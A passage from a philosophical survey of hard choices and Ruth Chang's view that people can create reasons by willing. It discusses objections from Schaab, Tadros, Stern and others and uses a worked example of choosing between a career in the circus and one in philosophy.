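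Even for her, there can be ordinary reasons not to toss a coin. The mother of Sartre's student might be hurt to learn that a coin had decided whether her son stayed. This is a reason against tossing the coin, but it doesn't favour staying or going. High stakes don't always count against randomising. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may have good reason to toss a coin, because it gives both a fair chance.

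Ullmann-Margalit came to think that picking was only one of the exceptions to standard decision theory. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), she argues that rational choice theory makes no choice difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be hard. In *Opting*, she argues that the theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones each need separate treatment. By big decisions she means those that transform the person who makes them. This gives another explanation of why choosing a career seems different from choosing soup: the person may no longer have the same ends when she lives with the decision as when she made it. It doesn't explain how to make such a decision.

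Even on Chang's view, an agent can get past a tie without a new reason. When options are on a par, people can drift, which means intentionally choosing an option without putting themselves behind any feature of it. Someone might go to law school because it is the path of least resistance or because it will please her parents. Chang considers drifting a rational response to such a choice, though she also writes that "Law schools are populated with drifters."

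She thinks we need to explain how people sometimes start with a hard choice and rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. Picking can't explain this, because someone who picks a can has no more reason to take it than before.

### Raz on the will

Joseph Raz contrasts two views of how people typically act. According to what he calls rationalism, an agent takes the option she believes the strongest reasons support. According to the classical conception, which he prefers, she takes one of the options she believes are eligible, meaning that her reasons don't favour some other option more. Elson's example is a town with five takeaway restaurants that are all better than the rest, though no comparison holds among the five. The agent uses reason to eliminate the other restaurants, then selects one of the five by an act of will.

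Rationalists can treat such cases as rare exceptions, but Raz thinks they are normal. As Elson reconstructs the argument, only desires could rank nearly all of a person's options, and Raz denies that desires provide reasons, so her reasons will often leave several options eligible. Elson is inclined to think that desires do provide reasons, and anyone who agrees can reject that step.

The classical conception explains how people can justify what they do at a tie. If a woman orders a takeaway and her neighbour asks why, she can say that cooking would have been healthier but delivery was more convenient. Convenience is a good reason for ordering in, although on another night she could have given an equally good reason for cooking.

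Chang objects to Raz's claim that wanting something can make it rational to choose it. Suppose someone wants a pear more than a banana, and the two are incomparable. Raz says her desire makes choosing the pear rational, even though it isn't a reason that bears on the comparison. Chang replies that if the desire was already relevant to which fruit she should choose, Raz counts it twice, and Chang asks why we shouldn't count the banana's potassium twice instead. If the desire wasn't relevant, she says, bringing it in changes the question.

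This is a good objection to giving desires a special role when reasons don't settle the choice, but Raz could drop that claim and keep the rest of his view. He could still say that the person eats the pear because it is sweet, and that nothing made the banana a better choice. But the will would then seem to play much the same role in choosing between a pear and a banana as it does in choosing between soup cans. Raz would also have to say that anyone who concludes the person had most reason to eat the pear is mistaken.

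In 2024 Kay proposed that structural rationality, or coherence among one's attitudes, licenses choosing what one favours. Suppose a woman thinks her reasons for law and for music are tied, but she favours music. It would be odd for her to choose law, and coherence could explain why without any new reason for music. However, the proposal doesn't help someone who favours neither option, and Sartre's student may have been in that position. Kay also has to explain how favouring differs from desiring. If the two are the same, those who think desires provide reasons will say there was never a tie.

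### Bratman on plans and policies

Unlike tossing a coin, Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains why people so often stick with what they decided. Once someone intends to become a musician, she stops considering options that are incompatible with it, such as a job that takes up every evening. She works out the means, such as finding a teacher, and doesn't reopen the question every morning, since constant reconsideration would use up time and prevent her from coordinating with other people. Policies work similarly over many occasions. Sartre's student could adopt a policy of giving his mother's needs more weight than the war when he deliberates, even though his reasons would also have permitted the opposite policy.

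Bratman denies that an intention automatically gives the agent a new reason for what she intends, since that would be bootstrapping. He later argued that agents have a reason to keep their plans coherent if they value governing their own lives. But this reason would support any coherent plan she might have adopted, so it can't have favoured music over law to begin with.

Acting on a plan also changes a person's circumstances. After two years of music lessons she has skills, friends and perhaps a contract, and these may give her more reason to continue than to start again in law. These are given reasons, even though she would not have them if she had decided differently. So she could start at a tie, pick music, and truly say two years later that she has most reason to be a musician. The theory of planning doesn't explain how she could truly say this on the day she decided.

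Chang denies that the commitments she has in mind are plans, policies or intentions, and says they don't bind the agent in the future. Someone can commit to building a life with George and undo the commitment the next moment if she finds she can no longer put herself behind his needs and interests. So Bratman's view explains persistence better than Chang's. On his view, a planner who abandons her plan every time she wavers is making a mistake about how to plan, whereas on Chang's, a person who loses her commitment no longer has the reason that depended on it.

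### Making a vague end more specific

Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram think that deliberation can be about ends as well as means. A person might start out wanting a good home and only gradually work out what that would be. Richardson calls this specifying the end, and thinks that a specification is reasonable if it fits well with the person's other ends. Millgram puts more emphasis on experience, through which people learn what matters to them. He argues that people often become able to compare their options by deliberating, and don't have to be able to compare them beforehand.

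Elson describes a similar process for desires. Someone looking for a house wants a comfortable place to read and a short commute, but has no settled view about how many minutes of commuting an extra square metre is worth. If her desires were more precise, they might favour one of the houses. In the earlier numerical example, this would mean replacing the range of permissible weights with a single one.

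Unlike picking, this explains why it makes sense to keep thinking when neither option is better. It can also explain how someone rationally concludes that she has most reason to take one of them. She might rent near each house for a month, discover that she hates the train, and conclude that she should buy the house near work. After renting, she has a given reason that she didn't have, or didn't know about, before.

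But her other ends and her experience may fit two specifications equally well. She could come to care more about reading or more about her evenings, and nothing she has learned favours either. The tie is then between specifications instead of houses, and she may have to pick. Elson says he often plumps for an option without forming a desire for it, and can see afterwards that the other option would have fitted his wants just as well. He uses this against a suggestion he finds in Raz, that having to choose makes people realise they want one option more.

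Whether picking a specification could give her a reason depends on what an end is. If ends are desires, she can't acquire one just by picking it, any more than she can decide to want a saucer of mud for its own sake. If ends are intentions, she can adopt one at will, but Bratman's worry applies again, because intending to live near work doesn't by itself give her more reason to live there.

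## How could an act of will create a reason?

Picking lets an agent choose between tied options, and planning keeps her committed to her choice afterwards, but neither explains how she could have most reason to take one option when she decides. Chang thinks she can, because people can will a consideration to be a reason. In 2009 Chang supported this idea with two puzzles, one about deliberation and one about why different people have most reason to lead different lives.

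### Two puzzles about rational people

Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one on the trapeze might be practically certain that her reasons favour neither. It seems rational for her to keep deliberating, even though she seems to have nothing left to find out, and she might conclude that she has most reason to choose one of them. But if a diner is practically certain that her reasons favour neither chicken pot pie nor roast squab, it is fine for her to pick, and further deliberation might even be irrational. Chang denies that the importance of careers explains the difference, because importance doesn't change whether the reasons have run out.

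Her solution divides deliberation into two stages. The agent first weighs her given reasons. If these don't settle what to do, she can then decide which considerations to make into reasons. This would explain why people agonise over considerations they have already weighed, such as the thrill of the trapeze, since they would still be deciding which ones to put themselves behind.

Chang argues that the agent wills a reason for an option rather than the option itself. On a simpler view, the agent wills the option and thereby adds weight to the reasons for it. Chang rejects this view because of choices between evils. Suppose someone must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and her reasons favour neither. If she wills the stranger's suffering, that may make causing it a worse option.

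The puzzle about different lives concerns what Chang calls rational identity. A person's rational identity consists of the reasons that determine what she has most reason to do, in the choices she faces and those she might face. It can differ from her character and from how she sees herself. For example, cheating is not part of a habitual cheat's rational identity if she has no good reason to cheat.

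Chang thinks people partly make their own rational identities, but it is hard to see how if being rational means responding to reasons. When an agent's reasons require one option, she can only comply. When she picks between two permissible options, she may change what she has reason to do later, but so would telling a lie. Her later reasons would then depend on something like a coin toss. If she can create a reason when her given reasons are tied, she can respond to all of them and still have a say in what she has most reason to do. One person might make the sight of a rare steam train her reason for spending weekends train-spotting, while her double makes a rare stamp her reason for collecting stamps.

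This also explains why most people can pick between dinners without creating a reason. Their rational identities involve their careers but not their dinners. A world-class chef might need to create a reason even when choosing a dinner.

The puzzles support voluntarism only if their premises are true. An opponent could say that people have most reason to live differently from one another simply because they have different desires and upbringings. Chang objects that rational identities would then grow like toenails, without the person's agency. But this objection assumes that people help shape their ideal selves, which her opponent doubts.

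In 2013 Chang added an argument from reasonable disagreement. Jane is choosing between painting and banking, and sensible people disagree about which she has most reason to choose. If normative facts favour banking and nothing further explains why, we can only tell Jane that this is how things are. Chang finds that unsatisfying for such an important and hard choice. On her view, Jane's given reasons may favour neither career. Jane's advisers disagree because each imagines being Jane and willing a different reason, and what Jane has most reason to do depends on which reason she wills.

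### What makes the consideration a reason

Chang's central claim is about grounding. On her account, one fact grounds another when it gives a necessary, non-causal explanation of the other. It isn't enough that the two facts always go together. If God's commands ground morality, the commands explain the moral facts, not the other way around.

Chang suspects that some grounding is a kind of creation. When parents name a baby Winston, their act makes it true that his name is Winston. She thinks the act and the fact are too close for one to cause the other, and that having a name doesn't consist in the act of naming. She offers no argument that this is a distinct kind of grounding, and says her account doesn't depend on that claim.

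Voluntarism applies the idea to reasons. Suppose an agent wills the thrill of the trapeze to be a reason to join the circus. The thrill is her reason, and her willing makes it one. If the thrill was already a given reason, it now counts twice, just as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. She could also have chosen something that had no bearing on the decision before, such as her cousin's whim that she join the circus. But it has to be the kind of thing that could count in favour of the option. The fact that someone is wearing red shoes is not normally a candidate reason to donate a kidney.

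Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, compares this act with stipulating the meaning of a word. A philosophy teacher wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful, so she stipulates that "glig" means exactly that. Her stipulation gives the word that meaning for her. She might have started using it that way without deciding to, as people sometimes do with slang. If she later calls a muddled paper glig, she makes a mistake, unless she has changed the meaning. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, says that an agent who neglects a reason she has created is similarly open to rational criticism.

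The analogy between creating a reason and stipulating a word's meaning fails because a commitment involves the agent herself. A teacher can stipulate a meaning for "glig" without caring about the word, but someone who wills a laptop's extra speed to be a reason to buy it takes a stand that speed matters to her. The analogy also fails because misusing "glig" breaks only a rule the teacher made up, while neglecting a created reason is supposed to be a failure to respond to a normative reason.

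The analogy cannot show that this failure is possible. It is easy to accept that a speaker can settle what her own invented word means, because its meaning depends on nothing else, but critics of voluntarism dispute whether an agent's will can settle what counts in favour of an action. Chang also says little about what willing is. In her 2013 account of commitment, she leaves it undefined, except to say that it involves putting one's agency behind something.

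### The limits on created reasons

In hybrid voluntarism, given reasons limit when an agent can create a reason, and a created reason can never overturn what the given reasons favour. Chang compares given reasons to a wall that people have to walk around. She thinks these limits make the power to create reasons easier to believe in, just as a bad painter who can't produce a beautiful forest scene on blank paper might manage it by colouring in a master's outline.

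In Chang's later papers, reasons can run out even when there is no tie. Suppose an oncologist is close to developing a cancer vaccine, and Harry, whom she has been dating, asks for one of her kidneys. The anaesthetic would dull the creativity she needs, so she has most reason to refuse, but there is no exact fact about how much more reason she has. Chang thinks the oncologist can still will Harry's need to be a reason. She then has more reason to donate than before, but she should still refuse. A created reason can decide what to do only when the given reasons favour neither option.

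In 2020 Chang put the condition in terms of measurement. If all that matters is how many lives an agent saves, then saving five is exactly five times as good as saving one, and the will cannot create a reason. If what matters is moral goodness, Chang thinks no scale with units can measure the options, so the will can create a reason even though saving five is better. She thinks most choices are like this, so people can create reasons nearly all the time. The condition also makes her view vulnerable, because she accepts that hybrid voluntarism never applies if every reason has an exactly measurable strength.

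Created reasons also hold only for the agent who creates them. Chang argues that if one person could will that Harry's need is no reason for a second person to donate, while the second person willed that it is, the second person's reasons would be contradictory. This rules out giving everyone equal power over everyone's reasons, but the argument needs a further premise to rule out a system in which people can create reasons for others and each person's own will takes priority when there is a conflict about her reasons.

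Finally, when an agent creates one reason rather than another, she doesn't do so for a reason. She might have a given reason to create a reason instead of tossing a coin, because it is good to have control over what she has most reason to do. But nothing guides her in making the thrill of the circus her reason rather than the satisfactions of philosophy. Chang compares asking for such a reason to asking what reason someone had to flinch rather than laugh when startled, although willing, unlike flinching, is intentional.

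She adds some qualifications. A person offered a hundred dollars to will a particular reason has an incentive to do so, but the money has no bearing on the merits of the options. An onlooker may think the agent would have done better to create a different reason. And someone who willed one thing this minute and another the next, for the rest of her life, might not be a unified agent at all. Still, committing resembles picking in that the agent has no reason to do it one way rather than the other, though the two differ in what reasons the agent has afterwards.

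### Committing and drifting

A person who drifts into law because she comes from a long line of lawyers may work hard at it and still not be committed to it. However, Chang says commitments don't require a conscious decision. A couple might live together for years, make more and more of their plans around each other, and become committed without either of them deciding to.

People can also be wrong about their commitments. Jane might think of herself as a free spirit who has most reason to paint, but according to Chang, she may have put herself behind financial security, so that she has most reason to be a banker. Someone who drifts into banking and someone who has committed to it without realising could therefore behave alike and give the same account of themselves. Chang tests whether a commitment persists by how things strike the person, for example whether a partner's need still strikes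 her as a special reason to help. This is some evidence, but a desire or a habit could make things strike her the same way.

### Two careers, from tie to commitment and back

Suppose a woman is choosing between the circus and philosophy, and that they are on a par. The earlier numerical example can serve as a model, with the circus at (8, 4) and philosophy at (4, 8) for excitement and intellectual satisfaction. At the ends of the range of permissible weights on excitement, 0.4 and 0.6, the circus is worth 5.6 and 6.4, and philosophy is worth 6.4 and 5.6. (Chang would not accept these numbers as real measurements, since exact measurement leaves no room for the will. They only show how the parts of her view fit together.)

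The woman commits to the thrill of the trapeze as her reason for joining the circus. Suppose this adds 1.5 to the circus's value, making it worth 7.1 and 7.9. The circus now beats philosophy under every weight, so she has most reason to join. If her commitment had added only 0.5, philosophy would still have been ahead at the low end of the range, and the tie would have remained. A created reason has to add more than 0.8 to break this tie. Chang accepts that creating a reason doesn't guarantee a verdict, but she doesn't explain what determines how much a created reason weighs.

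She doesn't discuss what happens if the woman then gets a slightly better offer in the other career, but her principles imply an answer. Suppose a philosophy department offers the woman a lighter teaching load, which raises philosophy's score for intellectual satisfaction.

| Philosophy's score for satisfaction | Philosophy's value at weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Given reasons favour | All her reasons favour |
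|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original offer) | 6.4 and 5.6 | neither | circus |
| 8.5 | 6.7 and 5.8 | neither | circus |
| 9.5 | 7.3 and 6.2 | neither | neither |
| 11 | 8.2 and 6.8 | philosophy | philosophy |

The slightly better offer doesn't change what she should do. Without her commitment she could have accepted either job, but with it she has most reason to turn philosophy down. An offer of 9.5 puts her back at a tie, where she could pick or commit again. At 11 her given reasons favour philosophy, so she should take the philosophy job even if she remains committed to the thrill.

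The last row depends on Chang's rule that given reasons come first. If the woman added up all her reasons, the circus would still lead at the high end of the range and the careers would be on a par. The rule has an odd effect when a commitment is strong. Suppose the created reason adds 3. When philosophy scores 10, the circus is ahead by at least 1 under every weight. At 10.1, her given reasons favour philosophy, so philosophy wins overall. This tiny improvement reverses the verdict without the careers ever being on a par. Chang's argument for parity assumes that a dollar of salary can't turn a worse career into a better one, so she needs to explain why such a small change could reverse what an agent has most reason to do.

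The commitment ends when the woman stops willing the thrill to be a reason, and a better offer does not by itself end it. If she stops willing it before she joins, only her given reasons remain, and if the offers are the original ones, she is back where she started. If she stops after a season on the trapeze, her partner may be relying on her to finish the tour. That is a given reason to stay for a while, even though the commitment that led to it has ended.

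### Love and personal commitment

Chang uses the same account to explain why people have special reasons to help those they love. A woman has reason to tip Harry, the barista who makes her coffee each morning, well and to ask about his iguana. If she were committed to him, she might also have reason to give him a kidney. Chang thinks the commitment explains the difference, and that being committed to him means willing his interests to be reasons for her.

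Such a commitment isn't a promise. A promise requires another person to understand and accept it, but someone can commit to Harry without his knowing. In a typical Hollywood romance, the bachelor privately commits to the heroine before he makes his wedding vows. The vows would bind him even without that commitment, but they would seem empty.

Chang reaches her account by eliminating the alternatives. She wants to explain how someone can make a commitment by deciding to, and how that commitment can last, be rationally optional, and give rise to special reasons. People can't acquire beliefs or desires just by deciding to. They can endorse their desires at will, but then they would be committed to their own feelings, as a narcissist might be committed to Harry. They can also form intentions at will, but intending to cut off one's thumb at noon gives one no reason to do it.

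Bratman's policies of treating something as a reason come closest to what Chang means by willing. Chang objects that if Harry's need isn't already a reason, it is irrational to treat it as one, and if it is already a reason, the policy doesn't explain why. She thinks willing avoids this dilemma because the agent makes the need a reason instead of pretending that it is one.

This argument by elimination works only if the special reasons come from the commitment rather than the relationship. A couple's shared history and reliance on each other could explain many of those reasons. Chang's example of someone who commits to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room is a better test, because it removes everything except the will. It is far from obvious that she now has any special reason to give him a kidney.

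Ending a commitment in a real relationship takes only a change of will, but it can have serious consequences. Harry may have come to rely on his partner, so she may owe him amends even after her created reasons are gone. "Lawyers call it alimony," Chang writes. Ending a commitment to a fictional character has almost no consequences.

### Could a principle or value do the work instead?

A normative power is the capacity to create reasons by willing, or by one's say-so. Promising, consenting and forgiving are the usual examples. In 2020 Chang argued that no existing norm, principle or value can explain how such a power makes an agent's reasons distinctively up to her.

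The norms of a practice can't by themselves explain how an act of will creates a reason. It may be a norm among torturers to inspire fear with power tools, but that gives nobody a reason to do so. A justified principle offers a better explanation, as in the standard account of promises. But a principle also gives someone a reason to swerve when a boulder falls in her path, and to make amends when she punches someone in the nose. She can choose whether to promise and what to promise, just as she can choose whether to throw the punch, but in each case the principle determines what reason follows.

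David Owens appeals instead to people's interest in having the authority to oblige one another. Chang points out that people also have an interest in outdoing their neighbours, but this doesn't give them the power to create reasons for themselves to frustrate their neighbours' pursuits. So Owens needs to restrict his account to interests that are part of a good life, and value then explains the power to create reasons.

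Seana Shiffrin argues that morally valuable relationships between autonomous people require the power to promise. Chang is unsure that they do, and recalls James Griffin remarking that he hadn't made a promise since he was twelve, because he made arrangements with people instead. Raz holds that people have a normative power if it is good, all things considered, that they have it. Chang objects that we could not then know which powers exist without knowing how people will use them. Her main objection to both views is that even if some value gives people these powers, that value produces reasons in the ordinary way.

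Chang tentatively concludes that the explanation must be metaphysical, and that the willing itself grounds the reason. She had already argued in 2013 that a principle could not play this role. The principle would have to give people reasons for willing something to be a reason, but in willing this, people presuppose that their will makes it a reason. If the principle were the real source, this presupposition would be false, and Chang doubts that a clear-eyed rational agent could follow such a principle.

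The 2020 argument shows at most that if people have a special freedom over their reasons, then principles and values don't explain it. T. M. Scanlon, who explains promising by a principle of fidelity, can reply that promisors don't have this freedom and don't need it.

Chang thinks this reply leaves out the agent. If being rational only means recognising and responding to reasons, it is a skill like playing chess, and a chess player can't create a reason to move a pawn three squares. She adds that an AI with a large enough database of reasons and appropriate responses might then count as a rational agent. She thinks this makes the usual view unattractive, but someone who holds that view could accept the consequence.

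## Do the objections defeat created reasons?

Chang's critics can accept that people commit themselves to careers, causes and partners. They dispute whether a commitment gives anyone more reason to do anything. An objection could therefore succeed without casting doubt on the psychology of commitment. The woman who joined the circus would still practise every day, turn down slightly better offers and feel bad about slacking off. Her only mistake would be to think that committing gave her more reason to join.

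### Willing a reason to do something vile

Darwall's worry about bootstrapping applies to acts of will too. If willing creates reasons, a cruel person could apparently make a stranger's pain a reason to hurt him just by willing it.

Chang answers that given reasons come first. In an online discussion at a 2020 philosophy conference, Brad Hooker asked about a choice between saving one person and saving a million. He suggested that the will might have a role when the numbers are one and five, but not when the difference is so large. Chang replied that the agent can create a reason to save the one, who might be her child, but will still have most reason to save the million.

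This preserves the verdict as long as the given reasons count against the vile act. If all given reasons came from desires, someone with only cruel desires might have no given reason to hold back. But that is a problem for desire-based views whether or not people can also create reasons.

The cruel person still ends up with some reason to hurt the stranger. Chang accepts this, and suggests that a reason which can't change the verdict may not differ much from no reason at all. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, points out that such a reason would still narrow the gap between the wrong act and the permissible one.

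Chang's reply also weakens one of her own arguments. She argued that intentions don't create reasons, using the example of someone who intends to cut off their thumb. But on her view, that person could apparently will the novelty of the experience to be a reason to do it, and this reason would be real but outweighed. If that isn't a problem for her view, a philosopher who thinks that intentions create reasons can likewise say that the intention creates a real but outweighed reason.

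Schaab's other case is harder for Chang because the act is permissible. Suppose Jane's given reasons favour neither banking nor painting, and she wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be a reason for banking. Her spite now determines what she has most reason to do. The priority of given reasons doesn't prevent this, since they favour neither career.

Chang could reply that disappointing poor people isn't the kind of thing that could be a reason for banking, just as wearing red shoes couldn't be a reason for donating a kidney. She calls this limit logical, but Schaab doubts that logic can supply it and suspects that it depends on what people already think red shoes are a reason for. Chang could instead say that a consideration must have some value before anyone can make it a reason. This would exclude Jane's spite, but what the will can do would then depend more on given values.

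So the bootstrapping objection gives Chang reason to restrict her view further, but not yet to abandon it. But the restrictions are not evidence that the power to create reasons exists. When someone's given reasons favour neither option, both are usually permissible, so even a false theory of what adds weight in such cases would rarely lead to shocking recommendations.

### Is committing just picking?

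Chang calls creating a reason "just something we do", and no reason guides it. So the woman who joined the circus seems to have picked a commitment instead of picking a career.

Chang answers that someone who commits puts herself behind a consideration, while someone who picks does not. But it is hard to say what part of her is behind it. If it is her love of danger, that should already have counted among her given reasons. If it is an earlier commitment, her reasons already favoured the circus and she didn't need to create another. If it is neither, the commitment doesn't seem to express anything about her.

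In *How is human freedom compatible with the authority of the Good?*, Stern finds a similar worry in the philosopher Iris Murdoch. She was criticising existentialists and analytic philosophers of her time who held that the will creates value. Murdoch thought their picture cut the will off from the world in which a person acts, and left an agent "thin as a needle" with whom few people could identify.

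Chang has since given a fuller description of willing. When Daniel Whiting asked whether an agent needs the concept of a reason to create one, Chang said no and called committing "highly unintellectual". Committing can involve treating some considerations as more important than others, or settling which choice one is facing. For example, someone reading comments online may be choosing between reading on and going for a walk, though she could have been choosing between donating to Oxfam and working a shift at a food bank.

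This means committing involves more than taking a can off a shelf. But habit and upbringing also affect which choices people think they face, and paying more attention to the thrill of the trapeze doesn't obviously make that thrill count for more.

Jaakko Reinikainen asked why an agent can't also create a reason when two options are exactly equal, like the two piles of hay in front of Buridan's donkey. Chang replied that equality leaves nothing undetermined for the will to settle. She added that it would be bizarre to use a "god-like" power where it is always rational to toss a coin. The second point assumes that committing is very different from tossing a coin, which is what the critic doubts. If willing really adds weight to an option, Chang needs to explain why it couldn't do so when the options are equal.

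Still, an arbitrary act can create a good reason. Suppose a man has one spare seat in his car and two friends who need a lift. He picks one and promises her the seat. He had no reason to promise it to her rather than to the other friend, but he now has a reason to drive her. Chang can therefore concede that people pick their commitments and still maintain that their reasons are different afterwards.

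The appeal to putting oneself behind a reason adds little to this reply, which depends on whether the act of will creates a reason. A principle can explain why a promise does, but Chang denies that a principle explains created reasons. If nothing else explains them, the woman has picked the circus and come to care about it a great deal without creating a reason.

### Can a reason bind someone who can cancel it?

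Schaab argues that a reason is normative only if an agent could fail to respond to it properly. Suppose a woman commits to a career in philosophy and then decides against it. If she made the commitment by an act of will and can end it the same way, her decision may simply end the commitment, in which case she never acted against it. Schaab concludes that on Chang's account, a commitment might make it psychologically hard to leave philosophy without making it a mistake to leave.

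It doesn't help Chang that other people may have come to rely on the woman. If they have, the woman might be at fault for letting them down, but not simply for failing to do what she had committed to. Nor can Chang appeal to a requirement that the woman's attitudes be consistent, because a general principle of rationality would then explain the force of the commitment, and the woman could satisfy that principle by changing her mind.

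Chang's comparison with invented words suggests an answer. The teacher who coined "glig" can change its meaning, but she doesn't change it every time she misuses the word.

Schaab doubts that commitments work this way, because it isn't obvious that someone can decide against an action while still willing that there be a reason for it. But Chang's oncologist does this when she wills Harry's need to be a reason to give him a kidney and still refuses him one. She wills a reason and not an action, so deciding against the action needn't cancel the reason.

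The same distinction lets Chang explain how someone can act against a commitment through weakness of will. A man who is committed to his partner might go to the pub on a night when she needs him. He still wills her need to be a special reason to stay, but he fails to respond to that reason.

But he could apparently avoid this failure by ending the commitment on his way to the pub. The reason may still have been real while the commitment lasted. Someone who loses her taste for opera may lose a reason to go, and few people who believe in desire-based reasons would conclude that she never had one. But if people can end their commitments this way, created reasons are a poor defence against temptation, and that defence is part of what people want from commitments.

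In one of Chang's own examples, commitments look harder to cancel. After a year of quarrels with Elba, a person finds herself unable to will Elba's needs to be reasons, and Chang says that the created reasons then disappear. Many relationships end like this, but it is odd that the person can't will something if willing is supposed to be under her direct control. If people can lose the ability to will, then willing is more like desiring than Chang suggests, yet her distinction between created and given reasons relies on our control over willing.

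### Schaab's alternative

Schaab keeps the idea that people create reasons by committing, but gives a different account of what they do when they commit. This account starts from Stephen Darwall's work on the demands people make of one another. Suppose Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. He has one reason to move because he is making her worse off, and another because she has the authority to demand that he move. Bella can remove the second reason by waiving her demand, but Arnold is still accountable to her if he ignores the demand.

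Chang and Darwall describe acts with the same reflexive structure. In Chang's account, an agent wills that there be a reason through that very act of will. In Darwall's, Bella's demand gives Arnold a reason that depends on her authority to make it. On Schaab's view, someone who commits makes a demand of this kind on herself. Schaab argues that authority has to be authority over someone, and in a commitment this can only be the agent herself. The agent must also accept the demand, much as another person accepts a promise. She can release herself from it, but failing to comply does not release her.

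Chang argues that commitments differ from promises partly because a promise needs someone else's acceptance. Schaab replies that Chang overlooks acceptance by oneself, although she grants that some moral commitments work that way.

It follows that commitments create obligations, which differ from reasons that merely recommend an action. If something more important prevents a person from keeping a commitment, she may still owe an explanation or feel guilty. People don't feel guilty about every recommending reason they don't act on, since they constantly have such reasons to do incompatible things. A recommending reason also consists in a fact, but it makes little sense to ask which fact an obligation consists in. Schaab therefore drops Chang's claim that the agent wills some fact to be a reason.

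The account puts moral limits on commitment itself. According to Darwall, people who make demands presuppose that everyone has equal standing to make them. Enslaving someone denies them that standing, so trying to commit to it creates no obligation. Other immoral commitments can create one, but moral considerations may outweigh it. Schaab expects the limits to rule out Jane's spite as a justification too, but does not specify exactly which considerations they exclude.

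This is a better treatment of Jane than Chang's. But many commitments don't seem to create obligations. A committed train-spotter who spends a sunny Saturday at the beach hasn't obviously wronged herself. Feeling guilty wouldn't prove that she had, because people can feel guilty about missing a run they had merely planned.

Schaab doesn't make commitments any harder to cancel, either. The philosopher Marcus Singer questioned whether people can have duties to themselves, since a person who owes something to herself can apparently release herself from it. Schaab's distinction between release and neglect explains how someone could fail to meet an obligation she hasn't cancelled, but so does Chang's distinction between willing a reason and deciding to act.

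### Is the new reason an ordinary one?

The redundancy objection is that people who make commitments gain new reasons, but only ordinary given ones. Chang accepts that commitments almost always bring given reasons, as when a couple set up house.

A critic can say that these are the only reasons there are. Chang's reply has to rest on what is true before anyone has relied or acted on the commitment. Suppose the woman commits to the trapeze on Monday morning, and by evening she has imagined her first performance and badly wants it. If desires provide reasons, she may correctly judge that evening that she has most reason to join. Only her morning judgement would need a created reason to make it true, and the critic can say that this judgement was premature.

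Reinikainen pressed Chang on how willing explains a reason differently from desiring. Chang agreed that, apart from control, the two work alike. Each grounds a reason, which disappears when the willing or desiring does. This makes created reasons less mysterious to anyone who already accepts desire-based ones. But that person also has less need for created reasons, because a desire that follows soon after the decision can do nearly the same job.

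A critic can even do without any new reason, as Jason Kay does in his 2024 appeal to coherence. The title of his 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, "The Normative Insignificance of the Will", sums up the position.

Victor Tadros gives a different kind of explanation in "Appropriate Normative Powers", which appeared alongside Chang's 2020 paper. He discusses the power to change rights and duties directly, as people do when they promise or consent. On his view, limiting a person's freedom can be an appropriate response to a decision, and no further value has to explain why. He rejects explanations that appeal to the benefits of having such powers or to people's interest in having them.

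Tadros also denies that freedom over one's reasons is what makes these powers interesting. In his example, a surgeon may perform a life-saving operation only if the patient consents. Consent removes the surgeon's duty not to operate, but it isn't a reason to operate, since consenting to a useless operation gives the surgeon no reason to perform it. The patient might even have a duty to consent for the sake of her children. In that case she would not be morally free to refuse, but she would still exercise a normative power by consenting.

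In the 2020 discussion, Tadros told Chang that created reasons are not the only ones without a basis in some further value. He thinks that people have a reason not to walk over a grave, and that nothing bad about the act explains it. Chang replied that created reasons are distinctive because the agent's willing grounds them, whereas nobody wills the reason about the grave. This answers the example, but Chang has more trouble with Tadros's other argument, that a deeper explanation might account for the fact that a reason can depend on someone's will.

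Chang calls powers that rest on a principle or value "weak" because they create reasons in the same way as any other act. She points out that creating a reason just by speaking doesn't set promising apart, since someone who hurls insults also gives herself a reason to apologise. Giving people reasons to do new things doesn't set it apart either, since a punch in the nose does that too.

But suppose it were a principle that when an agent's given reasons favour neither option, any suitable consideration she wills to be a reason is one. The woman would then have most reason to join the circus in the same cases as on Chang's view, and she would control which reason she had by controlling what she willed. The two views differ only on whether the principle or her will is the source of the reason, so no example of what someone has most reason to do could show which is correct.

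Jay Jian noticed that normative facts also have a role in Chang's account, because the will can create a reason only if the given reasons leave room for it. He allowed that these facts might be a background condition and not part of the source, much as a fire needs oxygen even though a match starts it. The distinction is reasonable, but someone who doubts that the will can be a source at all has little reason to agree with Chang that the will is the source and the normative facts are only a background condition.

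It matters which ordinary explanation the critic offers. If plans, other people's expectations or new desires provide all the reasons that follow a commitment, then willing by itself creates none, although people still commit. But if a principle gives willing its effect, the woman does change what she has most reason to do, and Chang is wrong only about the source of the new reason. The bootstrapping and revocability objections would also show that willing by itself creates no reasons, if they were sound. The arbitrariness objection would show only that people pick their commitments, unless the critic could also show that no reason follows.

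### Does freedom require created reasons?

Chang's case against the principle rests largely on freedom. She thinks that if people only discover reasons and respond to them, they are in a sense slaves to their reasons. Stern tests this against the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured traveller. As Stern imagines him, the Samaritan sees that the traveller needs care and doesn't regard robbing him or walking past as serious alternatives. He has nothing left to decide, yet it would be strange to call him unfree.

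Murdoch thought such cases show what is wrong with treating freedom as choice. Artists and saints may not feel that they are choosing what they do, and nobody thinks this makes them less free. She described choosing as "merely the move that we make when all is already lost". For Murdoch, freedom means seeing the world rightly and acting accordingly. She also asked what could make freedom itself valuable if its exercise creates all value. That is a good question for existentialists, but Chang can reply that the value of freedom is given.

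Stern uses Murdoch's account of imagination to argue that the will has another role, helping people discover what morality requires of them. The will is therefore active within practical reasoning, not only when their reasons run out. This is a good answer to Chang's complaint that rational agents would only be following a script. The priest and the Levite passed by the traveller whom the Samaritan helped, and seeing him as the Samaritan did may take effort and character.

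It is less helpful to someone choosing between the circus and philosophy. She might imagine both lives as carefully as anyone could and still find that neither is better. Murdoch would say that tossing a coin at that point is only a fictitious freedom. Chang thinks people can then have a say in what they have most reason to do. Stern's example can't show that Chang is wrong, because the Samaritan's given reasons settle what he should do.

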